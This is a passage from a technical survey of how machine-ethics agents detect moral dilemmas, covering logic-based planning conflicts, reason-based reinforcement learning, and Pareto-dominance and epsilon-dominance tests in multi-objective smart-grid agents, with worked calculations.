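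The 2018 paper describes a dilemma as a situation with no satisfying decision. Neither paper contains a procedure for detecting one. Bonnemains and colleagues note that a machine has to identify a dilemma before it can deal with it, but they leave that problem aside. Their calculation for the drone assumes that the agent already knows it faces a dilemma.

Bonnemains's doctoral thesis of 2019 comes closer to a procedure. It defines a dilemma as a situation with at least two decisions, each of them unsatisfactory either by its nature or by its consequences. Chaput later adapted this definition to agents that have scores instead of verdicts. In the terms of the earlier papers, one could write the condition for a set of decisions D as follows:

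- D contains at least two decisions; and
- for every decision d in D, either d is bad in itself or the consequences of d are unsatisfactory.

The bridge case meets this condition. Pushing the man is bad in itself, and doing nothing lets five people die.

The switch case shows that the second part is ambiguous. If "unsatisfactory" means worse than the consequences of another decision, the case is not a dilemma, because pulling the switch is neutral in itself and has the better consequences. If it means having any negative consequence at all, the case is a dilemma, because somebody dies either way. But then choosing whether to buy a sweet is also a dilemma, since buying it costs money and not buying it means going without. A useful test needs a standard between these two, and somebody has to decide how bad a consequence must be to count.

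A designer could instead use the three theories' verdicts directly and flag a dilemma when no decision is acceptable under all of them. This test would flag the bridge and drone cases but not the switch. Adding another theory can create new flags but never remove one, because a decision that is unacceptable under one theory still fails the test. An agent that used enough theories might therefore flag almost every case.

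### Values that no plan can satisfy together

An agent may be able to satisfy each of its values at some point but not all of them during one task. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) therefore test whole plans, which are finite sequences of actions. They write each value as a formula in *linear temporal logic*, which adds expressions such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary true-or-false statements. The logic can express "never do anything dangerous" and "eventually reach the destination", as well as more complicated values such as "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them".

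Let Ω be the agent's set of values, and let Sat(Ω, π, s) be the values in Ω that plan π satisfies when the agent starts in situation s. The agent faces a *moral conflict* if every plan, of any length, violates at least one value, so that Sat(Ω, π, s) ≠ Ω for every π. Grandi and colleagues use the term even when some of the values are not strictly moral. The definition also covers a single value that no plan can satisfy, although this is not a conflict between values.

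They illustrate the definition with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. Someone is blocking its way in a corridor far from the operating theatre. The robot can clear its path by asking the person to move, which delays the delivery, or by sounding a loud horn, which annoys people.

| Value or goal | Ask, then move | Sound the horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never do anything dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied |
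| Never annoy anyone | Satisfied | Violated |
| Reach the destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Reach it without delay | Violated | Satisfied |

The robot cannot get through without either asking or sounding the horn, so no plan satisfies all four. If the corridor were clear, it could move and satisfy them all, so this conflict comes from the situation. Other conflicts come from what the agent can do, or from values that contradict each other logically, and a designer could look for those before the robot starts work.

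An agent in a conflict can set aside some of its values until some plan satisfies the rest. Grandi and colleagues call the remaining set a *contraction*. They look for minimal contractions, which set aside as little as possible, and they define "minimal" in two ways. Under the first definition, a contraction is minimal if putting back any value would leave no plan that satisfies the whole set. Under the second, it is minimal if no other contraction keeps more values.

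In the corridor, the robot can set aside either avoiding annoyance or avoiding delay. Each choice keeps three of the four items, so both are minimal in both senses. Near the operating theatre, sounding the horn is dangerous as well as annoying. The robot can set aside avoiding delay, or both safety and avoiding annoyance. The second option is still minimal in the first sense, because the robot cannot arrive without delay and keep either of the other two. It is not minimal in the second sense, because it keeps two items while the other option keeps three.

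The first sense amounts to Pareto dominance with only two possible scores, 1 for a satisfied value and 0 for a violated one, so it too ignores how important the values are. Suppose an agent can satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". Each choice violates one value, so the two choices are minimal in both senses.

Grandi and colleagues therefore let the designer sort values into ranked levels. The program compares two plans on the first level and moves to the next only if they satisfy the same values there. In the example, safety comes first, avoiding annoyance second and the delivery goals third, so the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery to surgery, the designer can move the goals to second place, and the robot will sound its horn in the corridor. It still won't sound the horn near the operating theatre, because safety remains first.

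The ranking serves the purpose of the fourth clause, because it records which values take priority. It does not change which situations count as conflicts, since the definition does not include priorities. A designer who wanted fewer needless questions could have the robot consult a person only when several minimal contractions remain after ranking. The robot could also explain its choices, because it can always name the value or values that made one plan better than another.

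Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a conflict is *PSPACE-complete*, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Comparing two given plans is fast, so the hard part is mostly ruling out every other plan. An agent that looks only one step ahead and has six actions can easily check them all. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried their method on a robot.

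### Requirements that follow from reasons

The designers of these systems have to write down the agent's values or principles beforehand. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) instead describes an agent that learns its moral requirements from correction. In the running example, a robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It might knock people off if it collides with them, and anyone in the water will drown unless the robot rescues them.

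Once trained, the robot has two rules:

- If someone is on the bridge, do not push anyone off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

Each rule has a reason as its condition and an obligation as its conclusion. The rules are *default rules*, whose conclusions hold unless a higher-priority rule defeats them. Dargasz takes this approach from the logician John Horty.

To find out whether two obligations conflict, the robot works out which actions comply with each. Its six possible actions are moving up, down, left or right, pulling someone out of the water, and staying idle. For an obligation to achieve something, such as a rescue, a separately trained policy selects one action. For a prohibition, a safety filter returns every action that is sufficiently unlikely to break it. The two obligations conflict if no action is in both sets.

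Suppose the robot is next to someone on the bridge, and the quickest way to a drowning person is to move down, through the person on the bridge. The obligation to rescue allows only "down", and the prohibition allows only the other five actions. These two sets have no action in common, so the obligations conflict.

Dargasz states this condition for two obligations at a time. A program that checked only pairs could miss a conflict among three obligations. For example, if three prohibitions respectively allow only the actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, an agent can satisfy any two of them with one action, but no action satisfies all three.

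When obligations conflict and the robot has no priority between them, it chooses one at random. Dargasz uses random choice to avoid paralysis like that of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. If the robot chooses the prohibition, it takes whichever of the five remaining actions is best for delivering the package, and leaves the person in the water. Dargasz notes that this satisfies a disjunctive requirement, like the one some philosophers ascribe to Sophie.

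After the robot has acted, a *moral judge* can correct it. The judge, which may be a person, a group or a program, names the obligation the robot should have followed and the reason for it. If the robot has no rule linking that reason to that obligation, it adds one. It then ranks this rule above the ones it followed instead. The next time the same reasons conflict, the robot will attempt the rescue.

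The robot learns priorities from cases this way, so nobody has to foresee every case. But its rules depend only on whether anyone is on the bridge and whether anyone is in the water, so a correction about one person on the bridge would also apply when there were three. The correction also comes only after the robot has left someone to drown. Since the robot detects the conflict before it acts, a designer could have it ask the judge then instead of choosing at random.

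Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated worlds made of square tiles. The agent learned from the feedback how to reason and acted on the obligations it inferred. A rule-based program played the judge, so the tests do not show how well the agent would learn from people, who may contradict themselves or each other.

### What an agent with continuous actions lacks

Each of these tests finds a conflict by showing that no available option meets every requirement. This is straightforward when the options are pushing a man and doing nothing, or six moves on a grid. The smart-grid agent could check each of its few dozen candidate actions, but even if none were acceptable, an action it did not consider might be, such as a slightly different mix of battery power and bought energy.

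The symbolic tests also treat a requirement as either satisfied or violated. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their logic is less suited to values that an agent satisfies by degree, such as comfort and equity for the smart-grid agent. A designer can turn a degree into a true-or-false statement by choosing a cut-off. Suppose an action must score at least 0.6 on well-being to satisfy it, and at least 0.6 on equity. One action scores 0.59 on well-being and 0.9 on equity, and another scores 0.9 on well-being and 0.1 on equity. Each violates one value, so the planning test treats them as equally good compromises, even though the first almost meets both requirements. If the cut-off were 0.55, the first action would satisfy both values and there would be no conflict.

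The rule that human lives count for more than goods has a similar problem. Bonnemains and colleagues point out that it puts any fact about people above any fact about goods, whatever the amounts. A minor injury would then outweigh the loss of an entire factory.

Somebody also has to connect the options with the values. Bonnemains and colleagues decide by hand that pushing a man is bad, that saving the factory is a positive fact and that one death is proportionate to saving five lives. They call such judgements subjective and say that a formal model has the advantage of showing where they enter. Grandi and colleagues write down each action's effects and assume they are certain. Dargasz's robot learns its rules and some of its behaviour, but it still depends on the simulation to identify which morally relevant facts hold.

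Nobody could label the smart grid's actions in this way. Drawing 400 watt-hours from the local grid can be good or bad for equity, depending on the hour, how much energy is available and what the neighbours' agents do at the same moment. The agent therefore has to estimate from experience how well each action serves each value.

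## Learning a separate score for each value

To learn a score for each moral value, an agent needs a reward for each one. In their work on dilemmas, Chaput and colleagues take these rewards from four programs that act as judges. Each judge covers one moral value and weighs arguments about what the agent has just done. An earlier version merged the four judgements into a single number, but the version for dilemmas gives the agent all four as a reward vector, such as (0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2).

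A designer can also write each reward as a formula. In their earlier work on the grid, Chaput and colleagues calculate how equally comfort is distributed across the buildings, then repeat the calculation without the agent's own building. The difference is the agent's reward for equity. If equality is 0.80 with the building and 0.75 without it, the reward is 0.05. If every agent received the overall figure instead, a wasteful agent would get credit for its neighbours' restraint.

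### From rewards to scores

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent takes action a in situation s, earns a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′. It then updates its score for the action:

Q(s, a) ← α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − α)Q(s, a)

The part in square brackets is a fresh estimate that combines the reward and the best score available in the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the score moves from its old value towards the fresh estimate.

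When scores are lists, the new situation may have no best action, so the rule needs a change. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, the agent uses a list of weights, ρ, with one weight for each moral value. It multiplies each action's scores by the weights, adds up the results and finds the action a* with the highest total. It then updates the score for each moral value k separately:

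Qₖ(s, a) ← α[rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a*)] + (1 − α)Qₖ(s, a)

The weights determine which next action the agent assumes it will take. For example, suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that an action scores (0.6, 0.4) on well-being and equity, and the agent has just earned (0.8, 0.2) by taking it. In the new situation, the agent can take action X, which scores (1, 0.2), or action Y, which scores (0.3, 0.9).

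| Weights | Next action | New well-being score | New equity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | X | 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.15 | 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.39 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | Y | 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.835 | 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.705 |

The same action with the same reward ends up with different scores, because the two sets of weights assume different behaviour afterwards.

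### Turning continuous quantities into a table

Q-learning keeps its scores in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Because the smart grid's observations hardly ever repeat exactly, the agent would visit most cells no more than once and learn nothing reliable. QSOM, the algorithm that Chaput and colleagues developed from Smith's 2002 work, replaces the unlimited possibilities with a fixed number of typical examples.

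It finds these examples with *self-organising maps*. A self-organising map is a grid of points, each of which stores a list of numbers called a prototype. When new data arrive, the map finds the closest prototype and moves it towards the data. It also moves the neighbouring points on the grid, but by less. Over time the prototypes spread out over the regions where data are common. QSOM uses one map for situations and another for actions, and each step runs as follows:

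1. The agent finds the situation prototype closest to its eleven observations, which gives a row of the table.
2. It picks a column and reads the six amounts from that action's prototype.
3. It changes the six amounts slightly at random and carries out the changed action.
4. It receives its reward and observes the new situation.
5. If the changed action did better than the stored score predicted, the agent moves the action prototype towards it.
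6. It updates the score and moves the situation prototypes towards its observations.

Suppose a prototype sets "buy" to 0.40 and the agent tries 0.50 with a good result. If prototypes move a fifth of the way toward a successful value, the new setting is 0.42. Most of the random changes the agent tries are small, but an occasional large one can reach a better region that small ones would not.

Each score in this table therefore describes a region of situations and actions rather than one exact action in one exact situation. The agent receives the reward for the changed action but credits it to the prototype, and the prototypes move during learning. A small change in the observations can also switch the agent to a different row with different scores.

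### Exploring in five directions

In the fifth step, the agent compares lists of scores again to decide whether a changed action did better. If it compared averages, it would reject a change that greatly improved the equity score but lowered the other scores by slightly more in total. The agent would then never learn some of the actions a user might want to choose in a dilemma.

Chaput and colleagues avoid this by having several agents explore with different weights. Each *exploration profile* has its own maps, table and list of weights. With four moral values, there are five profiles. A general one gives each value a weight of 0.25, and the other four each give 0.9 to one value and about 0.033 to each of the rest. In the thesis trial, the five learned in the same simulation as 26 ordinary agents, so they had to compete for energy as they would in use.

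The small weights let an agent with a specialised profile detect improvements on the other values. If an action scores (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and a changed version scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the weighted total rises from 0.75 to 0.76 (ignoring later rewards). With weights of zero on the last three values, the totals would tie and the agent would discard the improvement. Chaput and colleagues add that gains on the other values cannot make up for a loss on the main one, which is true of large losses but not of tiny ones. Offsetting a loss of 0.1 would take a gain of 0.9 on each of the other three values, but offsetting a loss of 0.01 takes a gain of only 0.09 on each.

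The weights guide exploration and never choose an action for the user. Once learning ends, the agent pools the nine actions that each of the five profiles offers in a given situation, and the test for a dilemma uses these 45 candidates. The designers can therefore set the weights without knowing what any user prefers.

Chaput acknowledges that good actions could still lie between the regions that the profiles search. Some compromises are hard to find with any weights. If the extreme actions score (1, 0) and (0, 1), one of them always has a weighted total of at least 0.5, so a compromise that scores (0.4, 0.4) never has the highest total. Yet a user who wanted at least 0.4 on both values would accept only the compromise. If no profile has learned it, the agent will wrongly report a dilemma.

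### Trying every action equally often

Even when the profiles lead to the right actions, the agent can misjudge their scores. In the earlier example of a false trade-off, action A, which the agent has tried many times, scores (0.8, 0.7) on well-being and equity. Action B's true scores are (0.75, 0.3), but one lucky try makes them appear to be (1, 0.3). An unlucky first try can also make a good action look worthless.

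A simple model shows how slowly this kind of error disappears. Suppose B's reward for well-being is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5 on each try, and its score is the average so far. B wrongly appears to beat A on well-being whenever that average is above 0.8. The chance of this is 50% after one try, 36% after eight, 11% after 25 and 2% after 100.

Reinforcement learning usually makes the problem worse, because an agent trained to maximize reward keeps repeating the actions that already look good. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* therefore separates learning from use. In a *bootstrap phase*, the agent ignores how well actions score and always takes the one it has tried least in the current situation, breaking ties at random. Chaput first tried choosing every action at random, but some actions were tried more often than others, and the standard deviation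 of the counts within a situation averaged 2.4 and reached 6.6. Taking the least-tried action cut the average to 0.4 and the maximum to 0.5.

Equal counts make the comparison fair, but the scores can still be inaccurate. One of Chaput's experiments used 144 situation prototypes. With nine actions for each, 10,000 steps would allow fewer than eight tries per combination on average, and fewer still in rare situations. QSOM also keeps its learning rate constant, so recent rewards always count for more than old ones and the scores never settle completely.

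After the bootstrap phase, the agent freezes its scores. If the grid or the judges' standards change, the scores will be out of date until somebody reruns the phase. Chaput suggests alternating the two phases, or letting the agent keep learning while in use and record how uncertain each score is. Recording uncertainty would also help with false trade-offs, since the agent could gather more evidence before asking.

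### What the agents learned

The learning trial with twenty random sets of weights also indicates how much choice the pooled actions offer. Chaput and colleagues found that every agent earned a near-perfect average reward on at least one value, but all of them stayed near 0.2 on environmental sustainability.

Chaput and colleagues also calculated the *hypervolume*, which here is the share of all possible score combinations that at least one agent matched or beat. It was 0.103 out of 1, and they conclude that exploration could improve. Sustainability alone may explain most of the low figure. If no agent scores above 0.2 on one value, the hypervolume cannot exceed 0.2, even with perfect scores on the other three. A single agent scoring 0.2 on that value and 0.8 on the other three would give a hypervolume of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.102.

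Another measure, *sparsity*, describes the gaps between neighbouring results, and lower is better. It was 0.023, which they take to mean there were no gaps. But it would also be low if all the results were bunched together. They also warn that both measures depend heavily on the weights drawn.

The trial therefore gives reasonable evidence that the agents learned different trade-offs between well-being, affordability and equity. It gives no such evidence for sustainability, where the low scores could come from poor exploration, a strict judge or a grid in which no building can do much better.

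### Whether the scores are comparable

The agent compares scores from all five profiles as if they measured the same thing, but the worked example of the update rule suggests they may not. One set of weights gave an action scores of (1.15, 0.39), and another gave the same action (0.835, 0.705). Neither list dominates the other, so an agent that pooled them would treat one action as two options with a trade-off between them. Chaput's system removes near-identical actions before it shows the options to a user, but the user would still see only one of the two lists, chosen arbitrarily.

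Both lists may be wrong, because each is calculated as if the agent will keep following the same profile. The well-being score for a decision at noon, for example, is calculated as if the agent will also favour well-being in the evening. But the agent follows its user's choices, and if the user puts equity first in the evening, the noon score for well-being is too high. The size of the error depends on γ, because later behaviour hardly affects the score when γ is close to 0 but determines most of it when γ is close to 1.

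Each profile also has its own map of situations, so the same observations can fall into a broad category in one profile and a narrow one in another. Scores grow with the number of updates. In Chaput's example, a score might reach 6 after 5,000 steps and 11 after 10,000. The threshold test allows for this growth by dividing each score by a theoretical maximum, but that does not correct for different assumptions about the future.

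A designer could remove this source of error by putting all 45 actions into one table and relearning their scores with a single rule for what the agent does next. The best rule would be the one the agent follows in use, but each new answer from the user changes that rule, so the agent would have to revise its scores from time to time. The learning trial used the pooled scores, so it doesn't show how much difference this would make.

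### What a reward leaves out

Even accurate and comparable scores reflect a value only as well as the rewards they are learned from. Chaput and colleagues distinguish a moral value from the *ethical objective* that an agent learns to meet. They say that human dignity may be impossible to define formally, but that a designer can identify clear violations, such as killing someone, and punish those. They accept that the rewards may miss unusual cases. An agent could score well on dignity while violating it in a way that nobody had thought to punish, and a test based only on scores would not detect this.

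Even when the reward is right, an action that breaks a prohibition can score highly, because a score adds up rewards over time. Suppose an action violates someone's dignity and earns 0 on that value, but every later step earns the maximum of 1. With γ at 0.9, perfect behaviour from the start scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The violation loses only the first 1, so the action scores 9. A user who required 80% of the maximum would unknowingly accept the violation.

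A heavier punishment would lower the score of a violation, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. When a designer means "never", the agent should discard forbidden actions before it compares scores, much as the safety filter in Dargasz's robot does. If that leaves no actions, the agent has found a conflict between prohibitions and should ask for help, however good the scores are.

### Learning the rewards from people

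Designers may also misjudge what a value means to the people who hold it. Recent work tries to learn the rewards from those people instead. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate what a value means from how much a person cares about it. They represent the meaning with a reward for each value, which they call a *grounding*, and the person's priorities with a list of weights.

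One of their examples has two driving routes, scored on efficiency and sustainability. The city route scores (−1.8, −2.0) and the motorway scores (−2.1, −1.2). For a driver with weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the motorway scores higher overall, even though the city route is more efficient and efficiency has the larger weight. This result depends on the units. If the sustainability scores were a tenth as large, the totals would be −3.8 and −4.32, and the city route would score higher. Pareto dominance avoids this problem because it compares the routes on each value separately. An agent therefore doesn't need the weights to look for dilemmas, though it does need the grounding.

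One way to get evidence for a grounding from people is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from demonstrations by assuming that the person acted as well as possible. The basic difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero for everything fits any demonstration. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the learned rewards may identify the best behaviour but fail to rank the alternatives. This would be a serious fault in a dilemma, where every option is imperfect.

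They instead ask each person to compare two courses of action and say which is better for each value and which is better overall. The program learns one grounding for everybody and sorts people into groups that weight the values similarly. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) also learns several rewards from preferences, but emphasizes preferences that contain errors.

The 2026 tests used simulated people, so the researchers knew the true rewards. In a firefighting task, the learned rewards matched about 97% of new comparisons on professionalism and 95% on proximity, a value that favours saving lives at all costs. In a driving task, they matched about 88% for both achievement and safety but only 75% for comfort, so the agent would misjudge which of two journeys was more comfortable about one time in four. A rival method that does not look for groups did worse on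 comfort, at 65%.

Real residents would probably be harder to learn from. Both 2026 methods assume that people largely agree on what each value means, but fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal share of the work to another. The weights are also the same in every context, so they could not represent someone who puts warmth first only in winter. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues tested their method only on discrete situations and actions, so a designer would have to adapt it for the smart grid.

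A prohibition learned from people is still only a low score. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explicitly judges actions by their results, not by ethical imperatives. A norm enters the model only through its effects, such as punishment if somebody detects a violation. The article mentions one alternative, *prima facie duty learning*, which infers principles of duty from the actions people prefer. It notes that these principles may not match the values people hold, and that the method assumes everyone has the same preferences.

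Comparisons have one more limit, which affects what kind of test an agent can use. The 2026 work on societies turns total rewards R and R′ for two courses of action into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P = exp(R) / (exp(R) + exp(R′))

Totals of 2 and 1 give the same probability, 73%, as totals of 102 and 101. The answers therefore show which action serves equity better and by how much, but not whether either serves it well enough. An agent can use rewards learned this way to check for dominance. To set a minimum for each value, a designer would also have to ask people which actions they find acceptable.

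## First test, no action is best on every value

The simplest test for a dilemma compares the available actions with one another, so it needs no minimum scores. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* starts from Bonnemains's definition, in which every decision is unsatisfactory, and replaces his verdicts with value scores. Chaput calls the result a "naïve" definition:

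- An action is unsatisfactory if another action has a higher score on at least one moral value.
- A situation is a dilemma if every action is unsatisfactory.

Under the *no-dominance test*, an action is satisfactory only if it is best, or equal best, on every value. A situation is a dilemma when no action meets this standard.

Chaput connects this definition with regret, which Bonnemains also discusses. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions that score (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) on well-being and equity. The best attainable score on each value, taken separately, gives the *ideal point*, (1, 0.5), which neither action reaches. The first action falls 0.5 short on well-being, and the second falls 0.5 short on equity. Regret here means this numerical shortfall, and it doesn't imply that anyone did wrong or will feel bad.

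The test uses only the order of the scores on each value, so it needs no weights or common unit, but it ignores how good the actions are. If two actions score (0.95, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.95), the test flags a dilemma, although most residents would be happy with either. If they score (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1), it flags nothing, because the first action is best on both values.

### Ties and the Pareto front

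Chaput computes the test with the Pareto front and treats a front of more than one action as a dilemma, because actions on the front cannot dominate one another, so each must score lower than another on some value. This reasoning fails if the actions have identical scores.

Suppose two actions both score (0.9, 0.9) and every other action scores lower on both values. Neither dominates the other, so both are on the front. Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009) point out in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* that identical points can both be undominated. But neither action scores higher than the other on either value, so the situation is not a dilemma under Chaput's definition.

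Counting distinct lists of scores instead of actions removes the discrepancy. If one action is best on every value, it dominates every action with different scores, so the front contains only one list of scores. Conversely, if the number of actions is finite and the front contains only one list, that list has the best score on every value, because every action off the front is dominated by one on it.

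The two versions differ in a case like Sophie's, where both options score the same. Such a case is not a dilemma under the definition, but it is one if we count the actions on the front. Counting would also make a dilemma of a choice between two equally good ways to charge a battery. Chaput argues that actions with almost equal scores but different amounts still involve a compromise, because they differ in nature. This is a good reason to show the user both actions once the agent has decided to ask, but a weaker reason for the agent to ask in the first place.

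Ties can also come from ignorance. If an agent's tables start with every score at zero, all its actions tie in a situation it has never visited. Under the definition, this is not a dilemma, and the agent acts without knowing anything about its options.

### Why the test flagged every situation

In Chaput's first experiments, the front contained more than one action in every situation. When he merged the exploration profiles, it usually contained between 4 and 16 actions. In the trial with a user, it contained between 8 and 25. Chaput and colleagues later reported fronts of 5 to 28 actions, with a mean of 16, out of the 45 candidates at each step.

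Some of these actions are near-duplicates, so the system removes an action from the front if another one differs from it by less than 3% on all six amounts. Each filtered front still had between two and seven actions, so near-duplicates don't explain why no action was best on every value.

Chaput gives three reasons for the failure. One is that scores are continuous, so a tiny advantage on one value can keep a bad action on the front. For example, an action that scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) does not dominate one that scores (0.900001, 0, 0, 0). Under this test, the second action's lead of one millionth is a reason to ask the user, though hardly anyone would choose that action.

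Another reason is that the agent searches for different things under each exploration profile, so it finds actions that don't dominate each other. A large front therefore partly reflects how the agent searched. With only the general profile, it might have found fewer trade-offs in the same building at the same hour.

Each added value can also make it harder for one action to dominate another, because the action may score worse on that value. Chaput uses four values but notes that a designer could add dozens.

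### What chance alone would produce

Neither Chaput's chapter nor the later paper calculates what result the test would give with random scores. This short calculation shows that the number of actions and values is enough to make the test fail, even without specialised profiles.

Suppose each of the 45 candidates has an independent random score on each of the four values. The chance that a particular action is best on one value is 1/45, so the chance that it is best on all four is (1/45)⁴. Any of the 45 actions could be the best one, which gives a total chance of

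45 × (1/45)⁴ = 1/45³ = 1/91,125.

The test would therefore classify all but about one in 91,000 situations as dilemmas. If an agent met 10,000 situations, each with new random scores, there would be only about a 10% chance that even one was not classified as a dilemma.

With two values, we can find the expected size of the front by ranking the actions from best to worst on well-being. The first action is always on the front. The second is on the front only if it beats the first on equity, and the chance of that is 1/2. The third has to beat the first two on equity, with a chance of 1/3, and so on. For 45 actions, the expected number on the front is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/45, or about 4.4.

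For more values, Chen and colleagues give a formula that builds each answer from the ones before it. Let E(m) be the expected number of actions on the front with m values, and let H(k) be the sum 1 + 1/2ᵏ + 1/3ᵏ + … + 1/45ᵏ. Then E(1) = 1, and for 45 actions:

- E(2) = H(1) = 4.39
- E(3) = [H(2) + H(1) × E(2)] / 2 = (1.62 + 19.32) / 2 = 10.5
- E(4) = [H(3) + H(2) × E(2) + H(1) × E(3)] / 3 = (1.20 + 7.13 + 46.01) / 3 = 18.1

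| Number of values | Chance that one of 45 random actions is best on all | Expected number on the front |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 45 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,025 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 91,125 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 1 in 185 million | 32.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 760 trillion | 43.5 |

These results do not depend on whether scores bunch near the top or spread out evenly. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, explain that any independent, continuous scores can be converted to evenly spread ones without changing which actions dominate which. They also quote a common approximation for n actions and m values, (log n)ᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!, which is accurate only when n is very large. For 45 actions and four values it gives about 9, half the correct figure.

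Ilienko and Jin also show when dominance stops being useful. Among random points, almost none are dominated once the number of values exceeds about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of points. For 45 actions, this threshold is about eleven values, and fewer than one action on average would be dominated. An agent with dozens of values would have to show its user almost every action it had considered.

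The observed mean of 16 is close to the 18 that chance would produce, but the learned scores need not be random, since two opposite effects could cancel out. Actions that score well on every value make the front smaller because they dominate many others, while specialised actions make it larger. Chen and colleagues also study the case where a high score on one value limits the scores on the others. If 45 actions were drawn at random from the combinations of four scores that add up to no more than 1, their formula gives an expected front of about 36 actions.

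So a front of 16 actions is weak evidence of moral conflict. To use front size as a measure of severity, a designer would first have to compare it with the front size that the same number of actions and values would produce by chance.

### Defining a dilemma by equally good options

A designer could instead flag a dilemma only when the best options are equally good. This definition appeals to anyone who thinks that two comparable options must be equal if neither is better. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it, using an argument about Mozart and Michelangelo.

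Even someone who accepts the thesis should not base a test on it, because exact ties are rare among continuous scores. If an agent recorded totals between 0 and 1 to six decimal places, two random totals would match about once in a million comparisons. With such a test, the agent would hardly ever ask, so it would miss almost every dilemma.

Counting near-ties as dilemmas does not solve the problem, because how close two actions' totals are has little to do with how much a user would lose by choosing one over the other. Two actions that score (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.699) on well-being and equity have almost equal totals, but the choice between them is trivial. Two actions that score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6) have totals of 1 and 0.8, so a test for near-ties would miss them, even though the first sacrifices equity and the second well-being.

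### Ignoring small differences

The example with 0.900001 suggests keeping the no-dominance test but ignoring differences that are too small to matter. Researchers who search for Pareto fronts have a relation called *epsilon-dominance* that does this. Action x epsilon-dominates action y if

xᵢ + ε ≥ yᵢ for every value i,

where ε, or epsilon, is a small margin. With a margin of 0.01, the action that scores 0.9 on everything epsilon-dominates the one that scores (0.900001, 0, 0, 0).

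*Stochastic convergence of random search to fixed size Pareto set approximations* (Laumanns, 2007) uses epsilon-dominance to replace a large front with a small set of representatives. Every available action must have at least one representative that epsilon-dominates it. Under the repaired test, there would be no dilemma when a single action can represent all the others, which means that it comes within ε of the ideal point on every value. When ε is zero, this is the same as the original test, and it handles exact ties correctly.

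The repair also measures the degree of conflict. For each action, the agent finds the largest gap by which the action's score on any value falls below the ideal point. The smallest of these gaps is the margin needed to avoid a flag. If two actions score (0.8, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.9), the ideal point is (0.8, 0.9). The largest gap is 0.2 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, so the degree of conflict is 0.2.

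The random model shows how large the margin ε would have to be. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that an action comes within ε of the best score on one value is almost exactly ε + 1/45. The expected number of actions that come this close on all four values is then 45(ε + 1/45)⁴. When that number is small, it is also roughly the chance that the test finds no dilemma.

| Margin | Share of random situations without a flag |
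|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.3 | A little over a third |

With a margin of 0.01, the test no longer flags absurd cases like Chaput's, but it still flags nearly every situation. A margin of 0.3 flags noticeably fewer, but few people would call a loss of 0.3 on well-being negligible. Real scores are not spread evenly, so the figures for the smart grid would differ.

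The unevenness can also make the agent ignore a value completely. If every action scores between 0.15 and 0.25 on environmental sustainability, a margin of 0.1 would count every action as close enough to the best on that value. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (2020) mentions that each objective can have its own margin, which would help. But somebody would then have to decide how much of each value the agent may give up without asking, which is a moral decision much like choosing weights.

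A fixed margin of 0.1 becomes stricter as the agent learns, because scores grow with the number of updates. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes a multiplicative margin, which lets a score be worse by a factor of up to 1 + ε. A margin of 5% allows a gap of about 0.5 below a best score of 11 but only about 0.01 below a best score of 0.2. A multiplicative margin therefore suits scores that grow over time, but it makes the test very strict about values on which every action scores low.

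A designer could also use epsilon-dominance just to shorten the list of options. However, two actions can epsilon-dominate each other, as (0.8, 0.7) and (0.75, 0.74) do with a margin of 0.05, and an agent that deleted every epsilon-dominated action would delete both. The list may also stay long. According to *The Cone epsilon-Dominance*, the largest possible number of remaining points is the range of the scores divided by ε, raised to a power one less than the number of values. For four values between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, this is 10³, or 1,000, so all 45 candidates could remain.

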